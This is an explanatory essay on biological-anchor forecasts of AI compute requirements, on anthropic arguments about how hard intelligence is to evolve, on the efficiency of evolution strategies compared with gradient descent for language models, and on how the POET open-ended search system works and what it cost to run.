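They illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA, heads and tails were equally likely before you saw your room number. You were certain to get a low number if the coin landed heads but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%. Under SIA, you would have started by considering tails a hundred times as likely, because tails creates a hundred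 times as many people. The low room number exactly cancels this, so heads and tails are now equally likely.

The coin's two outcomes can stand for two theories, that intelligence evolves on most planets with life or that it evolves on only one in 10^1000. Under the self-sampling assumption, with intelligent beings as the reference class, all observers come from planets where intelligence evolved, whichever theory is true. Our existence therefore favors neither theory, and we need other evidence to choose between them.

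Under SIA, easy evolution becomes about 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution, because it produces that many more observers like us. Biological evidence that favored hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one would remove only 24 of those thousand orders of magnitude.

SIA does not imply that intelligence evolves everywhere, because any estimate of how often it evolves must also fit the late arrival of humans and the absence of visible aliens. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. But under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they live in one. People who find this unacceptable have a reason to reject SIA, and with it the easiest defense of the evolution anchor.

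### Octopuses and crows

Under SSA, the best evidence comes from abilities that evolved outside the human line, because our existence did not require them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large brains, good memories and tool use. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food from a tube.

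These cases make it unlikely that the steps from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain depended on extraordinary luck. Shulman sees three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from there, or there may be one very hard step between crows and humans. The common ancestor may also have happened to have an unusually extensible kind of nervous system, which all its descendants inherited.

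The last possibility is hard to rule out. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but they all use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. The kind of nervous system all these animals share may have evolved only once. A later event could also have helped several lineages at once. If large brains in both birds and mammals depended on the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs, crows and elephants benefited from the same lucky event as we did.

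An octopus's brain might also work in a way that does not scale up to human intelligence, just as chess programs beat people at chess but can do little else. On the other hand, the lack of a second human-level species is only weak evidence that the last step is hard. Humans wiped out their closest relatives and occupied the niche, so the first such species may usually prevent a second.

### What the timing shows

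The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. Humans therefore appeared about 80% of the way through the available time. If intelligence were very easy to evolve, it should have appeared much earlier.

Robin Hanson, an economist, compares evolution to picking a series of locks by trial and error within an hour, when some locks take minutes on average and others take days. Anyone who hears only about the successful attempts will think all the hard locks take about the same time, because any attempt that spent days on one lock would have failed. Similarly, we cannot tell from the history of life whether a hard step normally takes ten billion years or 10^100.

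The timing does limit the number of hard steps, meaning steps that would normally take longer than the whole habitable period. Shulman and Bostrom note that the chance of completing n such steps in time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets where all the steps succeed, the share that finish within the first 80% of the habitable period is therefore 0.8^n:

- With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did.
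- With seven, 21% would.
- With 20, about 1% would.
- With 100, about two in ten billion would.

Shulman estimates that there were zero to seven hard steps, with probably no more than one since the first primates. Several of these, such as the origin of life or of multicellular organisms, may have come long before brains, and a search that begins with neural networks can skip them.

Ahuja and Schmidt report the only numerical estimate of how luck affects the evolution anchor. Ege Erdil, whose energy calculation gave 10^45 FLOP, concludes that luck raises the requirement by zero to six orders of magnitude, which would put Cotra's figure between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP.

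The high end starts from Hanson's model of expanding alien civilizations, in which one such civilization arises for every 10^20 planets. Multiplying 10^41 FLOP by 10^20 would give 10^61 FLOP. But the AI researcher John Schulman argued that many short independent searches are worth much less than a single longer search. Under the t^n rule, with six hard steps, running a search ten times longer makes success a million times more likely, so overcoming odds of 10^20 to one takes a run about 2,000 times longer. With three hard steps, the run must be about five million times longer. With one hard step, the full factor of 10^20 applies.

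Erdil's low end assumes that the abilities that matter for general intelligence developed within the last ten million years. In Hanson's model, successive hard steps are usually hundreds of millions of years apart, so the change from apes to humans looks too fast to be one of them. This argument only works if the step could not have happened before there were apes. If any animal with a large brain could have taken it, it may have been possible for hundreds of millions of years before an ape became the first to take it. The timing would then be consistent with one very hard step near the end.

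The evidence from crows and from timing makes it unlikely that a search starting from simple nervous systems would face a long series of improbable steps. It cannot rule out a single improbable step, and the timing does not show how improbable that step might be.

### A bound or a forecast?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, rejects biological anchors altogether. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary of his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that AI advances through new kinds of algorithm, and that the algorithms that produce general AI will look nothing like current ones. On this view, extrapolating from current methods is like expecting ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, to match GPT-3 given enough computing power. He expects new algorithms to bring general AI much sooner than the anchors imply.

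Carl Shulman and another commenter replied that computing power drives most improvements in algorithms, because researchers fairly quickly find the best algorithms for the computing power they have. If they are right, new paradigms arrive soon after the hardware that makes them useful, and growth in computing power remains a good guide to the timing.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky makes a more modest claim for the evolution anchor. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote her report. He calls the anchor "very conservative" because machine learning progresses much faster than natural selection. He sees it as an answer to people who think that human brains reason in some way that no current method can match, since a rerun of natural selection should be able to rediscover whatever is special about human brains. Even this analysis gave about a 50% chance of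 transformative AI by 2100. He titled a follow-up essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

Yudkowsky's objection weakens a forecast much more than it weakens an upper bound. If somebody invents a far more efficient method, general AI will need less than 10^41 FLOP, which is what an upper bound allows. But the bound tells us little about when this will happen. Suppose someone believes the requirement lies between 10^26 FLOP and the bound, and considers each order of magnitude equally likely. With a bound of 10^41, each order of magnitude has a probability of 6.7%. Raising the bound a millionfold, to 10^47, lowers this only to 4.8%.

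Jennifer Lin, another critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, identifies a different weakness in the bound. Evolution searched a much larger space of designs than AI researchers have explored. Brains have complicated feedback connections and wiring that changes during life, whereas a typical neural network of 2020 kept the same structure throughout its training. A search restricted to such networks might never find what evolution found, however much compute it used. A search broad enough to include brain-like designs avoids this problem, but most of the designs it tries may be useless.

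### How the anchors are used now

Economists and forecasters still build on this approach. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, credits Moravec and Cotra as inspirations for linking computing power to what AI can do. One of its main inputs is T, the training computation at which AI can perform essentially every task in the economy. Another is the "FLOP gap", the number of orders of magnitude below T at which automation begins to spread. Between those two points, each further order of magnitude automates an equal share of the remaining tasks.

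For instance, if T is 10^36 FLOP, the gap is six orders of magnitude and 10% of tasks are already automated, then automation starts to spread at 10^30 FLOP. A training run of 10^33 FLOP, halfway through the gap, brings the automated share to 55%. If T is 10^41 instead, the same run is below the 10^35 starting point and automates nothing new. A user who puts T at the evolution anchor will therefore predict a much slower economic transformation than one who puts it at 10^36, the median that *GATE* cites from an earlier forecast by Tom Davidson.

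*GATE* counts "effective" FLOP, which include improvements in algorithms since 2025. If algorithms become 10,000 times as efficient, a run of 10^32 actual operations counts as 10^36. Cotra's figures assume the methods of 2020, so comparing them with current models requires a similar conversion. *GATE* cites estimates that algorithms gain about 0.4 orders of magnitude in efficiency a year. That is a factor of about 250 over six years, so training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is like using 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020.

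That is close to the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, which requires the least compute of her hypotheses and to which she gave a weight of only 5%. Models trained with about this much compute write working software and prove new mathematical theorems. They do not yet meet her definition of transformative AI, but they can do far more than one would expect if training had to repeat a large part of evolution's computation.

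### Human text as borrowed search

Language models learn from human text, which already contains the results of brain evolution and thousands of years of culture, so we can't conclude from their training compute that an evolutionary search could produce similar abilities with 10^26 FLOP. Similarly, a student can learn calculus from a textbook in a year, although it took much longer to discover.

The training budget leaves out all of this earlier work. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Cotra equates to about 100 human lifetimes of experience. She estimates that a brain performs 10^24 FLOP by age 32. Multiplying that by the 100 billion people who have ever lived gives 10^35 FLOP, a generous estimate of all the thinking behind human culture. This is a billion times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run and a millionth of Cotra's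 estimate for the evolution of the brain.

These totals do not show how much computation the text saves. Most human thought never contributed to any book, and a model learns only part of what is in its training text. A search that started with random networks in a simulated world would need a substitute for what the text provides, including language itself. Nobody has yet produced abilities as general as a language model's without human data, so the amount of computation a search from scratch would need is almost as uncertain as it was before language models succeeded.

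## Is selection cheaper or dearer than gradient descent?

Selection needs much more compute than gradient descent to train a neural network from scratch, because each trial yields only one score, and the gap grows with the number of parameters. Selection does far better at fine-tuning, which improves a language model that gradient descent has already trained at a particular task.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

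Evolution strategies (ES) are the easiest kind of evolutionary search to compare with gradient descent, because both look for the direction in which the score rises fastest. An ES program makes many copies of a network, changes every parameter in each copy by a random amount and scores the copies. It then moves the original network toward the changes that scored well. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the gradient as:

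(1/(nσ)) × Σ F(θ + σεᵢ)εᵢ

- θ is the network's current parameters, a list of d numbers.
- εᵢ is the random change in trial i, a list of d random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- σ sets the size of the changes.
- F is the fitness function, so F(θ + σεᵢ) is the score of the changed network.
- n is the number of trials, and Σ adds up their results.

Multiplying each change by its score gives the successful changes more weight. Changes to a parameter that doesn't matter are as likely to be positive as negative, so they cancel out, but only over many trials, which is why evolution strategies (ES) need so much compute.

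A linear objective, which has the same slope everywhere, shows how slow this is. Suppose the program subtracts the current score from each result, and the axes are chosen so that the true gradient has length 1 and points along the first axis.

1. Trial i changes the score by σuᵢ, where uᵢ is the part of εᵢ that lies along the first axis.
2. Along the first axis, the estimate is the average of uᵢ², which has an expected value of 1.
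3. Along each of the other d − 1 axes, the estimate is the average of n products of uᵢ and an unrelated random number. Its expected value is 0 and its variance is 1/n.
4. Together, the errors on those d − 1 axes have a squared length of about (d − 1)/n.

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about 1/√(1 + d/n), where 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means a right angle. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ratio of useful to useless movement for ES on language models.

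With 10,000 trials and a billion parameters, the cosine between the update and the true gradient is about 0.003, which is an angle of 89.8 degrees. That cosine is 100 times larger than for a single random direction, but nearly all of the movement is still perpendicular to the gradient.

Sideways movement doesn't affect progress on a linear objective, but it reduces progress on a curved one. If the landscape curves equally in every direction and both methods use their best step size, an ES update makes about n/(n + d) as much progress as a step along the exact gradient. In the example, that is 1/100,000. Matching one gradient step would take 100,000 updates of 10,000 trials each, or a billion trials, one for every parameter. A larger population doesn't reduce this total, because an update with ten times as many trials makes only ten times as much progress.

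Each trial takes less computation than a gradient step because it needs only a forward pass, in which the network computes its answer. Gradient descent also needs a backward pass to work out how each parameter affected the error. Salimans and colleagues estimate that skipping the backward pass saves about two thirds of the computation. In this example, evolution strategies (ES) would still need more than 300 million times as much computation as gradient descent.

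More general results lead to the same conclusion. Salimans and colleagues cite an analysis by the mathematicians Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny in which the number of steps grows in proportion to d. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, add that each trial takes more computation in a larger network. If a developer raises the number of trials in proportion to the parameters to keep the estimate equally accurate, the computation per update grows with the square of the network's size, so a network twice as large needs four times the computation.

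This arithmetic assumes that the changes are random. It does not apply to searches in which a language model proposes the changes.

### How much information selection supplies

The physicist David MacKay estimated the limits of selection by counting bits of information. In his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), he models a genome of G genes, each either good or bad. An organism's fitness is its number of good genes, and in every generation the fitter half of the offspring survive. Learning whether an individual is in the fitter half provides at most one bit.

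Without sex, MacKay's population gains about one bit per generation. Offspring differ from their parent only through mutations, which mostly do harm once the genome is fairly good, and two lineages that each find a good mutation cannot combine them. With sex, the gain can reach about √G bits per generation, where G is the number of genes. Each child inherits a random mixture of its parents' genes, so siblings typically differ by something like √G good genes, and keeping the better half raises the average by a similar amount. A genome of 10^8 genes would therefore take roughly 10^4 generations to optimize with sex, compared with roughly 10^8 without it.

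The model favors sex because it assumes that genes contribute to fitness independently. When genes work only in combination, mixing two genomes can break up those combinations. The model still shows that how a search combines its survivors can matter as much as how many candidates it tests. ES combines candidates more thoroughly than sex does, because every update is a weighted average of all the trials.

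ES can also learn only as much information as its scores contain. Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters in 500 updates of 30 trials each, scoring every trial on 800 puzzles. If each puzzle is marked only right or wrong, a trial has 801 possible scores and provides fewer than 10 bits. The run therefore provided at most 150,000 bits, or about 18 kilobytes, whereas the model's parameters take up about 14 gigabytes. That may be enough to bring out a skill the model already has, but it could not contain most of what a language model learns from text.

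### When most parameters don't matter

A problem can be easier than its number of parameters suggests. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a simple model that predicts one number from several inputs. Duplicating every input doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder. Halving the noise and the learning rate then makes ES behave exactly as it did before. In their experiments, larger networks did slightly better than smaller ones.

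In the mathematical model that Dailey and colleagues use, the penalty for sideways movement depends on the landscape's curvature summed over all directions, so flat directions add nothing. If only 1,000 of a network's billion directions were curved, all as sharply as the direction of the gradient, matching one gradient step would take about 1,000 trials instead of a billion.

### Making trials cheaper

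Evolution strategies are easy to spread over many computers because the computers exchange little data. If they all start with the same random seeds, each can reconstruct the others' random changes and only needs to receive their scores. For a network with a billion parameters, a gradient takes about 2 gigabytes at 2 bytes per number, while 10,000 scores take about 40 kilobytes.

Computers running an evolutionary search don't have to stay synchronized. In *Trust, but Verify*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation of evolving multicellular organisms on 64 processors. It ran at 47% of the speed that perfect scaling would give when the processors had to wait for each other, and at 92% when each could continue at its own pace. However, asynchronous scoring can favor candidates that are quick to test over better ones. Neither kind of parallelism reduces the total computation.

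Skipping the backward pass also saves memory, because the computer doesn't have to store the intermediate results of the forward pass. *EA4LLM* (2025) reports that ES used less than a quarter of the GPU memory of gradient-based training for models with at least 4 billion parameters. (GPUs are the chips on which developers train most AI models.)

Ordinary ES uses GPUs inefficiently because each trial has its own version of the network's parameter tables. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) introduces EGGROLL, a method that builds each random change from two narrow tables. A full change to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters contains nearly 17 million random numbers, but the simplest EGGROLL change needs only 8,192. The GPU can process the unchanged network once for all trials and add a small correction for each. This made training about a hundred times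 faster for billion-parameter models with large populations.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the simplification adds only 0.098% to the random error of ordinary ES in tables of that width. EGGROLL therefore greatly reduces the compute needed for each trial but leaves the number of trials roughly the same.

ES can also optimize scores that have no usable gradient. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES to train models to judge their own knowledge. The model answers a question and, in a separate conversation, reports whether it knows the answer. The score depends on whether the two responses agree. The paper argues that standard backpropagation cannot connect the two conversations. Reinforcement learning also learns from scores and could in principle use this one, so ES is convenient here but probably not the only option.

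### Early measurements, 2017 and 2018

Experiments at OpenAI by Salimans and colleagues in 2017 made evolution strategies (ES) popular again, though they are now mainly of historical interest because the networks were tiny by current standards. On most Atari games, ES matched A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method of the time, but needed 3 to 10 times as much data. With about the same computation, it did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28. On simulated robots, it needed 0.3 to 8 times as much data as TRPO, another reinforcement learning method.

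With ES, teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took 11 hours on one 18-core machine but only 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. That is about 200 core-hours versus 240, so adding cores saved time but slightly increased the total computation. POET later used ES to train its walkers.

These comparisons favor ES more than the theory suggests because reinforcement learning doesn't have an exact gradient either. It has to estimate from scores which actions were good, and the random error in that estimate grows with the number of actions in an episode, while the error in ES does not. ES therefore does best when rewards arrive only after a long series of actions.

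Architecture search tests selection on choices that have no natural gradient, such as whether a network should have five layers or six. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google evolved image classifiers by training about 20,000 candidate networks on 450 GPUs for a week, or 3,150 GPU-days. Evolution found good networks sooner than reinforcement learning did on the same hardware.

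Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang published a gradient-based alternative, *DARTS*, later that year. It blends the options, so that a connection might be 60% one operation and 40% another, which lets gradient descent adjust the percentages. The search took about 4 GPU-days. The resulting network misclassified 2.76% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, compared with 2.55% for the best evolved network.

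Gradient descent accounts for at most part of this 800-fold saving, and some of it came from newer GPUs. Real's team trained every candidate separately, while DARTS trained a single large network that contained all the options. ENAS, another 2018 method, also shared one set of parameters among its candidates but chose between them by their scores. It took about half a GPU-day and reached an error of 2.89%. Most of the saving therefore came from not training each candidate from scratch, and a search that relies on scores can achieve it too.

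### Training language models from scratch

Chaubard and colleagues provide the clearest recent comparison with exact gradients. They trained networks of about 8.4 million parameters to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of text. Their score-based method is closely related to ES. It moves each parameter up or down at random and tests each combination of moves along with its reverse. With 64 combinations per update, the formula for a linear objective gives an alignment of about 0.003, the same as in the billion-parameter example.

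After 50 GPU-hours, the score-based network had an error of 3.06 bits per byte, and a network trained by backpropagation had an error of 1.47. These errors are equivalent to the uncertainty in choosing among about eight and about three equally likely characters, respectively. The hardware and training recipes differed, but even the longest score-based run, which used about 42,000 GPU-hours, over 800 times as many, had an error of 2.47 bits per byte. This run used 256 very small networks, which may account for some of its disadvantage.

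Two other results support the theory. After around 150 GPU-hours each, runs with 64 and 1,024 combinations per update ended with the same error. Splitting the network into two independent halves, each with its own data and score, reduced the error from 2.89 to 2.54 bits because each score then depended on half as many parameters. In a similar comparison using backpropagation, splitting the network made the error slightly worse.

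Sarkar and colleagues report a case in which ES beat backpropagation. They used ES to train a small character-level recurrent network with only whole-number arithmetic. With 1,048,576 trials per update, the network reached 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained with backpropagation. Both were trained on the same amount of text per update, but ES needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The transformer also used plain gradient descent, which usually trains transformers less well than the adaptive methods developers prefer. The experiment shows that ES can extract more from limited data by using far more computation, at least against a weak baseline.

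When Chaubard and colleagues reproduced EGGROLL on their own text, it did worse than their simpler score-based method with a similar amount of compute. *EA4LLM* describes ES "pretraining" of much larger models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The error fell steadily at every size, but the paper notes that ES may need more data than gradient-based training.

### Fine-tuning pretrained language models

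ES looks much more competitive when the model has already learned from text. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared ES with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and gradient descent makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

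ES scored highest on all seven models, with only 30 trials per update and the same number of scored answers as every other method. It averaged 44% accuracy, compared with 29% for the best version of GRPO. On the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, ES reached 14%, while reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing.

Later work disputes the size of this lead. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared the same ES program with a different implementation of GRPO. On two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, ES finished within three to four percentage points of GRPO using a comparable amount of computation. Qiu and colleagues had reported 37% for ES and 15% for GRPO on one of these models. The quality of the GRPO baseline may therefore explain much of the original gap.

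Sarkar and colleagues found that EGGROLL beat GRPO on two reasoning tasks when both had the same hardware and time. They used RWKV models, which need little memory for each answer, so a GPU could test 1,024 answers at once with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO. The two methods performed similarly with Qwen models, which are ordinary transformers. Kaya and Hashemi have since improved EGGROLL by replacing its two tests per random change with one. Their version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none, but they didn't compare it with a gradient-based method.

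The table summarizes the main experiments on language models. Gradient descent had already trained every model in the fine-tuning rows.

| Experiment | Model | Trials per update | Computation | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaubard and colleagues, from scratch | 8.3 million parameters | 64 combinations, each tested both ways | 50 GPU-hours | Backpropagation, equal GPU-hours | 3.06 bits per byte against 1.47 |
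| Sarkar and colleagues, from scratch | 6 layers, 256 units wide | 1,048,576 | 180 times the baseline's GPU-hours | Transformer with plain gradient descent | 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58 |
| Qiu and colleagues, fine-tuning | 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | 30 | Same number of scored answers as baseline | PPO and GRPO | 44% average accuracy against 29% for GRPO |
| Sarkar and colleagues, fine-tuning | 1.5 billion parameters | Up to 1,024 | One GPU, same time as baseline | GRPO | 35% on Countdown against 23% |
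| Sarkar and colleagues, fine-tuning | 7 billion parameters | Up to 8,192 | 8 GPUs, same time as baseline | GRPO | Better than GRPO on school mathematics |
| Sarkar and colleagues, fine-tuning | 14 billion parameters | Not directly comparable | 384 GPU-hours | None, because GRPO needed too much memory | From 13% to 30% on a 2024 mathematics competition |

Fine-tuning is only a small part of the computation behind these models. The 500-update run by Dailey and colleagues scored 12 million answers, which took about 8 × 10^19 FLOP at a guess of 500 tokens per answer. Their model belongs to the Qwen 2.5 family, which was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so gradient descent had already used about 10,000 times as much computation as the ES run.

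### Why 30 trials can be enough

ES succeeds on these models even though the formula for a linear objective makes that look impossible. With 7 billion parameters and 30 trials, the formula implies that each update moves the model about 15,000 times as far perpendicular to the gradient as along it. Dailey and colleagues also observed that, for much of their training runs, all 30 changed models did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving.

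Suppose the original model scores 80% and four changed copies score 61%, 60%, 59% and 56%. In a space with billions of dimensions, random changes all have almost exactly the same length, so each copy loses a similar number of points by moving so far from the original. Subtracting the average score of 59% removes that shared drop and leaves differences of +2, +1, 0 and −3. These differences still show which directions are better. The program then combines the four changes into a single step. With the settings Dailey and colleagues used, this step is about 11 times shorter than a trial change, which reduces the drop by a factor of about 120.

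Smaller trial changes produced some copies that beat the original, but training progressed more slowly because random variation in the scores hid the differences between good and bad directions. Larger populations increased the improvement per update only up to around 30 trials, which suggests that most of the sideways movement was already harmless. The landscape around a pretrained model must therefore be nearly flat in most directions, at least for this task.

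Sideways movement also partly cancels out over a run. Dailey and colleagues report that Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that the total change in a model's parameters closely follows the formula for a random walk. For their own settings, the formula gives a distance of about 170 after 500 updates, while the useful movement adds up to at most 0.25. The ratio of distance to useful movement falls from 15,000 for a single update to about 700 for the whole run.

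Parameter changes that barely affect performance on one task may affect it on another. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* reports that ES changes the parameters far more than GRPO does and damages abilities the model had before fine-tuning, which scores on the new task alone would not show.

The success of ES is also weak evidence about methods that simply keep the best candidates, as natural selection does. Dailey and colleagues tried moving the model only in the direction of the best of the 30 copies. It improved, but much less than with the weighted average. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) found a sharper difference on an artificial landscape with 128 parameters and many small ripples. A genetic algorithm that kept only its best offspring never reached the target region once 32 or more parameters affected the score, and a larger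 population helped little. With shallow ripples, ES reached it in all 24 runs even when all 128 parameters affected the score. The same paper found that the genetic algorithm had an advantage in some simulated control tasks, but the advantage faded with larger networks.

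## How does POET work, and what did it cost to run?

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that creates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while training the walkers to cross them. POET solved courses that its training method could not solve directly. One run took about 61,000 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core). That is very little by today's AI training standards, but the neural networks and the simulated world they learned in were also very small.

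### Goals that mislead a search

Researchers call a score deceptive when it makes a search discard the stepping stones that lead to a solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a simulated robot that scores higher the closer it finishes to the goal of a maze. Some dead ends are close to the goal, so robots that drive into them come to dominate the search. The correct route passes through points farther from the goal, and selection removes the robots that stop at those points.

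Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards a robot for finishing far from where other robots have finished. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search produced a successful robot in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting parents by closeness to the goal succeeded in only 3 runs, no better than picking them at random, which succeeded in 4.

The walls of the maze helped novelty search by limiting where a robot could end up. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, a robot could always end somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and search guided by the goal score succeeded in 2.

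Quality-diversity algorithms select for performance again, but only among similar candidates. One example is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses some features, and the algorithm keeps the best candidate it has found for each combination of their values. For example, it might keep the fastest robot of each height and weight. An altered copy of a tall robot may turn out to be the fastest short one, so a discovery in one category can help in another.

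In all these methods, the problem stays the same. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) instead evolved mazes and robots together. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. The mazes grew more complex without any explicit reward for novelty. However, Wang and colleagues point out that a robot gains nothing by getting better at a maze it has already solved. The method also discards any maze that is slightly too hard for every current robot, even if one could soon learn to solve it, whereas POET keeps such problems and trains on them.

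### POET's loop

POET maintains up to 20 two-dimensional obstacle courses, each paired with a neural network that controls a walker. The obstacles are gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. The walker has a motor at each hip and knee, and ten sensors measure its distance to the terrain. It earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. POET counts a course as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

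A run begins with flat ground and a random network, and then repeats these steps:

1. Create courses. Once a walker scores at least 200, its course may reproduce. POET makes up to 512 copies of the eligible courses and changes their settings at random, for instance by making the stumps 0.2 units taller.
2. Check the difficulty. A copy of the parent course's walker attempts each new course. POET discards the course unless the walker scores between 50 and 300, because a lower score suggests that the course is too hard to learn from and a higher one that it is too easy.
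3. Favor novelty. POET compares the settings of each remaining course with those of the five most similar courses, past or present. It admits the most unusual courses first and removes the oldest ones when the list is full.
4. Train the walkers. Each network takes one step of evolution strategies (ES) on its own course, based on 512 trials.
5. Try transfers. POET tests the walkers from all the other courses on each course, both as they are and after one ES step there. If the best of them beats the current walker, it takes over the course.

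POET trains the walkers in every iteration but performs the other steps less often. In the 2020 version, it tried to create courses every 150 iterations and to transfer walkers every 25.

A walker on flat ground shows why transfers help. It had learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up, which worked well enough that ES did not find anything better. At iteration 400, POET created a copy of the course with small stumps and placed a copy of the walker on it. The copied walker kept tripping, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred it back to the flat course, where it replaced the original. With further training it reached a score of 349, while the original walker reached only 309 after 3,000 iterations.

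About half of the roughly 19,000 transfer rounds in each run ended with a new walker taking over a course. Some of these replacements were probably false positives, because a walker's score varies from one attempt to the next.

### The 2019 experiments

Wang and colleagues first tested whether ES alone could solve courses that POET had created and solved. They trained new walkers directly on five of these courses, with five attempts per course and up to 16,000 ES steps per attempt. On the courses with a single type of obstacle, the best score was 39.6, far below the 230 needed for success. On a course that combined gaps, stumps and rough ground, the best score was 19.2.

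The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle. A walker that stands still keeps the points it has earned, while one that tries to jump and falls loses 100. The score was deceptive, as it was in the maze, because a walker learning to jump would at first score lower than one that stood still.

In the second test, ES trained on a curriculum that started on flat ground and moved to a slightly harder course whenever the walker scored 200, until it reached the target course. Each attempt could use as many ES steps as POET had used on the chain of courses leading to that target. Targets were rated by how many of three thresholds they met: stumps at least 2.4 units high, gaps at least 6 wide and roughness of at least 4.5. ES with the curriculum often solved courses that met one threshold ("challenging") but failed on those that met two ("very challenging") or all three ("extremely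 challenging").

This comparison favors POET in two ways. The targets were courses POET had already solved, so it never had to reach a goal chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot guarantee reaching one. The budget also excluded the steps POET spent on branches that did not lead to the target. A developer who wanted one particular skill would have to run the whole search and might still not get it.

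In the third test, they ran POET three times with transfers switched off. These runs solved no extremely challenging courses and covered less of the range of possible courses. This is good evidence that transfers matter, but transfers account for about 40% of the ES trials in a normal run (as calculated below), so the runs without them did considerably less searching if they had the same number of iterations.

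### Enhanced POET

The original POET could only vary a short list of settings, so it was bound to run out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add neurons and connections to this network, so the terrain can become increasingly intricate.

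These landscapes have no stump heights or gap widths to compare, so POET instead measures novelty by ranking all the walkers by how well they do on each course. Two courses are similar if they produce similar rankings. With three walkers, the ranks become 0.5 for the best, 0 for the middle one and −0.5 for the worst. If walkers A, B and C finish in that order on both flat ground and a gentle slope, the distance between those two courses is 0. If C walks with one leg raised, it may come last on flat ground but first on a course with stumps. If B stays in the middle and A comes last on the stumps, the distance between that course and the flat one is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4.

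This calculation uses nothing specific to walking, so it could work for other kinds of tasks. Before ranking the walkers, POET replaces very high and very low scores with fixed values, because differences between complete failures or between near-perfect walkers carry little information about what there is to learn. On the original type of course, the general measure needed 82.4% more computation, counted in ES steps, than the hand-designed one to achieve the same results.

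Wang and colleagues also reduced the computation that transfers need. POET now gives a visiting walker an ES step and a second test only if the walker first beats the best of the current walker's last five scores. With this rule, POET reached the same results using 79.7% of the former computation. The share of transfer attempts that replaced a walker fell from 50% to 22%, which suggests that many of the earlier replacements were due to chance. If the effects of the two changes multiply, Enhanced POET needs about 45% more computation than the original on the same type of course.

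To measure progress, the same paper introduces ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A new course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers so far, including archived ones, and if POET eventually solves it. The original POET's count leveled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at the end of the 60,000-iteration runs, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses taking longer to learn.

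ANNECS counts courses but doesn't measure how much their solutions add to what the walkers can do. A thousand kinds of uneven ground can all raise the count while requiring only better walking. A rising ANNECS is therefore better evidence that the search has not stalled than that it is approaching general intelligence.

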